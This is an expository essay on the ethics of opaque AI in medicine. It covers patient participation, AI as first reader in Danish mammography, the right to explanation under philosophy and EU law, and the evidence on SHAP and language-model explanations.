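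Muralidharan and colleagues also consider letting the patient choose. The doctor could say that she favours treatment X, for reasons she can give, while an algorithm that is right more often than the average clinician recommends Y for unknown reasons. This is perhaps the most direct amendment to Mary's case, since it tells Mary about the conflict and lets her decide how much an explanation matters to her. It does not work when patients are unconscious or when doctors must choose which of two patients to treat. Even patients who can choose may struggle to weigh a doctor's reasons against an algorithm's record.

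Søren Holm, a bioethicist at Manchester and Oslo, and Thomas Ploug of Aalborg University question how often doctors need to explain anything. In *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making* (2024), they compare doctors to car mechanics. Most people are content to leave the car in the morning and collect it in the evening, and a very simplified explanation does them no injustice. But a mechanic who refused a customer's request to explain would do wrong. Holm and Ploug therefore treat explainability as an option for patients. Doctors should be open to reasoning with patients who want to, but patients have no duty to take part.

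This limits the conflict to patients who ask, and Bjerring and Busch already concede that some patients want little part in decisions. But Mary does ask, and her doctor cannot give her even a simplified answer. Holm and Ploug also reject the idea that an explanation succeeds if it produces trust, because a doctor could then succeed by mentioning only reassuring facts about a system. By that reasoning, Mary's doctor would have to do more than make her feel confident in the network.

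In earlier work, Ploug and Holm proposed that patients have a right to contest AI diagnoses. In Gerdes's summary, this right would entitle patients to information about the health data a system uses, its possible biases, its accuracy and its role in the decision. She doubts that most patients could use this information. Even a patient who knew data science might be unable to tell whether researchers had prepared a clinical dataset properly, and patients would have to take in this information along with the news about their own health. She thinks the scheme is better suited to the experts who assess systems for hospitals.

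### What patients say they want

Studies of public opinion give some support to both sides. Gerdes cites a 2021 Danish choice-based survey by Ploug and colleagues, in which respondents chose between options that differed in several features. They cared most that doctors remain responsible for treatment, then that AI be explainable, and then that it be tested for discrimination. By contrast, Blackman and Veerapen cite a 2021 study of two citizens' juries, which weighed accuracy against explainability, as evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones.

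Interviews give a better idea of how patients expect to take part. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 outpatients at the University Hospital of Basel and 21 professionals who work with medical AI. They used short scenarios, including one in which AI supports a doctor's decisions. Patients tended to see AI as inevitable and too complex for them to influence. Some planned to rely on their doctors, while others accepted or rejected AI based on a value judgement. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues warn that both responses could turn patients into passive recipients of care.

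That warning resembles Bjerring and Busch's worry about a new paternalism, but the cause is different. If patients already believe that they cannot understand AI, explaining one output better may not be enough to involve them in the decision. Other research suggests that people understand more than this belief implies. Gerdes describes a 2022 study by Richardson and colleagues, who held 15 focus groups with 87 people aged 18 to 91. Participants recognised that a system trained on biased data could preserve existing biases in healthcare.

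These studies recorded attitudes, mostly towards hypothetical systems, and did not test how well patients decide after an unexplained recommendation. The Danish results do suggest that people want a responsible doctor at least as much as an explanation, and black-box medicine, as Bjerring and Busch define it, still involves a doctor.

### AI as first reader in Danish breast cancer screening

The conflict may also depend on the kind of care. Jensen and Bjerring (2026), in *Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, examine breast cancer screening, where patients and doctors barely talk. Denmark invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram whether or not they have symptoms. The appointment takes about five minutes, with no opportunity for further consultation. Two radiologists then read the images without seeing each other's assessments. If they disagree,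 a third reading at a consensus conference determines whether the woman needs more tests.

The Capital Region of Denmark, which was short of radiologists, tested an AI system as the first reader of mammograms. The system gives each mammogram a risk score from 0 to 100 (0–42 is low risk, 43–74 medium and 75 or more high). It replaces the human first reader for low-risk images. A radiologist still does the second reading, without knowing what the first reader concluded or whether that reader was a person.

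Jensen and Bjerring use this case to test what they call the Non-Autonomous AI Principle, a set of three demands that guidelines and ethics papers often treat as one:

- AI should respect the autonomy of patients and doctors, leaving them able to form their own informed judgements;
- clinicians should be able to monitor, question and challenge its outputs;
- AI should not have final authority, or the same formal standing in decisions as a clinician.

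Jensen and Bjerring argue that the screening programme strains all three. The radiologist cannot set the AI's assessment aside, because any disagreement sends the case to the conference. She cannot question it, because she never sees it. It also counts for as much as her own. Yet Danish health authorities promote the arrangement, so Jensen and Bjerring conclude that the principle does not hold everywhere in medicine. They suggest that people accept AI here partly because radiologists are scarce, and partly because faster reading shortens the frightening wait for a possible cancer diagnosis.

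The evidence cited for acceptance comes largely from policy documents and press reports. These show that officials approve of the system, which is weaker than showing that women and radiologists find it ethically acceptable. The AI also has less power than the argument suggests. It cannot clear a woman by itself, because a radiologist reads her images too. The radiologist cannot overrule the AI, but could not overrule a human first reader either, so the new element is that one of the two readers cannot answer for its judgement.

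Jensen and Bjerring do not extend their conclusion to all of medicine, and they contrast screening with the prevention of sudden cardiac death. At-risk patients interviewed by Maris and colleagues (2024) wanted a doctor to be present and to take responsibility for decisions that involve personal judgement, such as whether to implant a pacemaker. AI in that setting has to leave this role to the doctor.

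The 2026 paper does not cite Bjerring and Busch, but the contrast suggests a limit to their argument. Doctor and patient are not deliberating together when two readers check a mammogram, so an opaque system has little to disrupt. Opacity becomes a serious problem if the patient turns out to have cancer and must choose between treatments, which is where Mary's case begins.

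## The right to explanation and whether explanation methods can satisfy it

Bjerring and Busch argue that Mary's doctor falls short of an ideal when he cannot say why the network ranks surgery first. Many philosophers and the European Union go further and hold that people affected by an automated decision have a right to explanation, a moral or legal claim to learn why the system made that decision.

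A right puts a duty on someone, unlike an ideal, which can give way to another ideal without anyone doing wrong. If Mary had a right to explanation, the hospital would owe her an account of the ranking, and without a good excuse it would wrong her by relying on a system that nobody could explain. Such a right would settle much of what Bjerring and Busch leave open. But the conflict they describe would remain even if Mary had no such right, because her doctor would still have no reasons to share with her.

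### The moral case for a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, a leading defender of the right, bases it on "informed self-advocacy" in *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022). This is the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. When people cannot avoid an institution, she argues, its power over them is fair and legitimate only if they have this ability. She describes how Washington, D.C., used a complex model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain it. Evidence that something went wrong is often not enough for self-advocacy. A job applicant who learns that her credit score counted against her may not know that employers treat it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign of it.

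Vredenburgh accepts that a right must not overburden those who have to honour it. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, and only experts can use detailed ones. Tailoring each explanation to the person would help but be too burdensome. She therefore asks for a high-level account of the rules and the reasons for them, general causal facts about how people can get a different result, and free expert help.

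This would not help Mary much. The hospital could tell her its rule of recommending the treatment with the best predicted chance of success, but she would still not know why the hormonal treatment scored so badly for her. The hospital could not give her the causal facts either, because researchers cannot explain the network's correlations.

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base their case on trust. When people hand over their data, nobody can tell them in advance everything a learning system will do with it, so their consent is incomplete. A company can make up for this by being ready to explain itself afterwards, both to people it has harmed and to people who only want an update. This argument concerns consent to the use of data, whereas Mary has to consent to an operation.

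In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that anyone can supply explanations that serve these purposes. She argues that a useful explanation must identify, at the right level of detail, a factor that made a difference to the decision. Someone refused a mortgage might learn that her short loan history counted against her. To judge whether that was fair, she would also need to know why it counted, since it might indicate how responsibly she borrows or merely track wealth. She would then be asking for a reason, and Taylor thinks it may make no sense to ask an automated system for one. Even the factors that made a difference may be impossible to extract from an opaque system. Taylor also thinks that a right to explanation would demand far more openness from institutions than anyone ever asked of bank managers.

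Taylor cites London on the opacity of ordinary medicine and proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. Outcomes can show that a system treats some group badly, whatever the reason. They are less useful to a patient facing a single decision, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect autonomy. *No right to an explanation* also rejects a right to explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

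### What European law requires

European law recognises a right to explanation that covers little of black-box medicine. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a customer had "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used. Providing a formula would not be enough, and the duty applies even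 if the system is complex. In a case like hers, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

The GDPR right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". In black-box medicine a doctor makes the decision, so the right will usually not apply. The boundary is not entirely clear, though, because Dun & Bradstreet only supplied an assessment and the phone operator refused the contract. A clinic whose doctors adopted every output without thinking might struggle to show that a person had made the decisions, but the ruling concerns credit and does not settle that question.

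Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking*. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the right covers high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. That annex includes areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Medical devices belong to Annex I, so Article 86 does not cover a diagnostic network merely because it is a medical device. It might still cover a system that decided who was eligible for care, since that could count as controlling access to an essential service.

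In July 2026 the European Union published an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, which kept 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general date of application but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Those rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the 2028 date covers medical devices.

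Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules and the regulation's stated reasons for the delay do not mention it. But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so people may struggle to enforce the right before December 2027.

### Do only high-stakes decisions count?

Both laws limit the right to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and philosophers often limit it in a similar way. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, examine what they call the Simple Stakes Thesis, on which a decision creates a right to explanation if and only if its stakes are high. They argue that this is too simple, because a low-stakes decision may belong to a pattern of decisions that together have high stakes, and then it may also create the right.

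The Austrian case shows how this could happen. Losing one cheap phone contract is a minor setback, but the same credit assessment could also prevent a customer from getting a loan and a flat. In a hospital, an algorithm might postpone a patient's check-up by a few weeks. This would hardly matter once, but it could matter a great deal if it happened every year.

Munch and colleagues conclude that the right is more demanding than people have recognised, and that stakes are harder to use as a test in practice. A hospital that looked at each decision separately could miss the pattern across them. It would also owe more explanations than it expected, and providing them would cost money.

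### The cost problem and the tumour example

In *Can large language models help solve the cost problem* (2024), Munch and Bjerring assume for the sake of argument that patients have a right to explanation. Their "cost problem" is the expense of giving each affected person an explanation they can understand. Hospitals would have to buy and maintain software, but Munch and Bjerring expect staff to be the main cost. A specialist must interpret the technical output for each patient and select what is relevant, because too much information can also prevent an informed choice. Vredenburgh avoids this expense by not requiring personal explanations, but Munch and Bjerring want them and ask whether language models could make them cheap.

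They imagine a hospital that uses a black-box network to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, based on features such as size, shape, density and the patient's medical history. To explain a diagnosis, the hospital adds SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a post-hoc method that gives each feature a score for its contribution. The scores account for the gap between the network's average estimate and its estimate for this patient:

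estimate for the patient = average estimate + score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ

SHAP calculates the scores with a method from game theory that divides a joint payoff fairly among players.

| Features the network can use | Estimated probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Size only | 40% |
| Density only | 30% |
| Size and density | 70% |

Adding size first raises the estimate by 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40%. Adding it after density raises the estimate by 40 points, from 30% to 70%. SHAP averages the two increases, so size scores 30 points. By the same method, density scores 20. The two scores add up to the full 50-point rise from 20% to 70%.

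Few patients could understand a chart of such scores, so the hospital trains a language model to put them into words. The hospital collects past cases with their features, scores and diagnoses, and medical experts write explanations answering questions patients might ask. The model learns from these to write similar explanations for new patients. One patient might read that her tumour appears benign, that its size and density were the main considerations, and that her family history played a minor role. Munch and Bjerring cite a working prototype, TalkToModel, which answers questions in ordinary language about a predictive model, including how the model's output would change if the data changed. In the credit case, the Court of Justice suggested that information about how the output would change could be enough.

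Munch and Bjerring think this could greatly reduce the cost, but they have three ethical worries, one of which is discrimination. Patients have to put their questions into words, and people with higher social status tend to be better at this. Doctors have class biases too, but unlike a text-based model, they can see from a patient's face that she is confused or anxious.

Language models have since got better at handling speech and images, which may narrow this gap. Patients in the Boston study of AMIE were able to describe their symptoms to a language model, but the study does not show whether people who express themselves less easily would get equally good explanations of another system's output.

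The second worry is fabrication. A language model might tell a patient that her disease is mainly genetic when her lifestyle caused it, and she might then see no reason to change. This example combines two errors, misreporting the SHAP scores and treating them as causes of the disease. The scores describe what moved the network's estimate, not what caused the disease, so even a model that reported them perfectly could mislead a patient about her illness. Misreporting is easier to catch because software could compare each sentence with the scores. Munch and Bjerring suggest checking explanations against medical literature, auditing a random sample, and having people review high-stakes ones. But most explanations in cancer care have high stakes, so human review would bring back much of the cost.

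Munch and Bjerring also worry about privacy. Language models can leak confidential details from their training data, and malicious users can write prompts that extract more. Hospitals could restrict access, or add statistical noise during training so that nobody can reliably infer facts about an individual patient. They call for pilot studies of how well such systems work with real patients.

### The attack on post-hoc explanations

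A language model's explanation can be no more accurate than the scores it starts from, however well it is written. Critics had attacked SHAP and similar methods before anyone proposed pairing them with language models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. She urged people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead.

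In 2021, Babic and colleagues called post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they reassure users without giving them real understanding. Ghassemi and colleagues argued the same year that knowing how a model arrived at an output does not show that the output is true. An earlier experiment had found that some methods produced plausible explanations even for untrained models.

Rudin's argument proves less than it may seem to, because a post-hoc explanation can leave things out and still be useful, as a road map does. The main difficulty is that a doctor usually cannot tell where the explanation departs from the network, whereas a driver soon notices when a road is missing from the map.

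Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's reasoning. Human experts often give explanations that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on those explanations. In one experiment, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with different input. Hatherley and colleagues argue that a doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system and can better judge how much weight to give its output. She can also justify her decision by combining the explanation with information about who built the system, how they tested it and where it tends to fail.

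### Checking the 4.7-point gain

Their main evidence that explanations improve accuracy comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In one experiment, 113 American radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. All saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the score. In a second experiment, 48 Siemens factory workers looked for defects in circuit boards with the same two kinds of help.

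| | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Lesions or defects found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The 4.7-point gain is in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of diseased images and the share of healthy images that radiologists judged correctly. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without, so the whole gain came from healthy images, where the figures imply that false alarms fell from about 32% to 23%. Fewer false alarms spare patients needless scans, but a reader who sees only the 4.7-point figure might assume that the radiologists caught more disease.

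Hatherley and colleagues also quote the study's statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This was true of the factory workers, but the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong outputs than those without. The medical experiment therefore does not support the idea that explanations help doctors catch an AI system's mistakes. It fits better with the critics' fear that explanations make people more likely to agree with the AI.

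Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other results that count against them. In various experiments, post-hoc explanations did not increase trust, and empty explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Some explanations failed to reveal that a model was relying on a misleading correlation. Others were biased, made people defer more to the machine, or made the human-AI team perform worse than it did without an explanation. But they also cite one study in which explanations reduced overreliance.

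They answer that human explanations can also be biased and cause overconfidence, and that hospitals can limit the harm. For example, software could require doctors to record their own judgement before showing them the AI's. They claim only that post-hoc explanations are one useful tool among several. The mixed evidence supports that claim, provided hospitals test each kind of explanation on the task doctors will use it for.

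### Would this answer Mary's question?

Bjerring and Busch doubted that a list of 1,237 variables would help Mary. A language model could now shorten the list to the five variables with the highest SHAP scores. But if her estimate depends on more than a thousand variables, those five may account for only a small part of it, and a fluent paragraph about them would mislead her.

A SHAP explanation would also hide interactions between variables. In the invented tumour case, size and density together raise the estimate by 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and SHAP splits those 20 points equally between them. With 1,237 variables, there are 764,466 pairs that might interact this way, as well as larger combinations.

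A short list could still help Mary find mistakes. If the list included an outdated fact about her, she could correct it, and the doctor could run the network again. This would serve the part of the right to explanation that concerns contesting errors.

Deliberating about treatment is harder, because the patient's doctor could not say which items on the list matter medically. If the list showed that holidays in Italy had lowered her estimated risk, booking another might change the estimate without making her any healthier. A radiologist with a heatmap is in a better position, since she can look at the highlighted spot, judge whether it is a lesion, and tell the patient what she sees.
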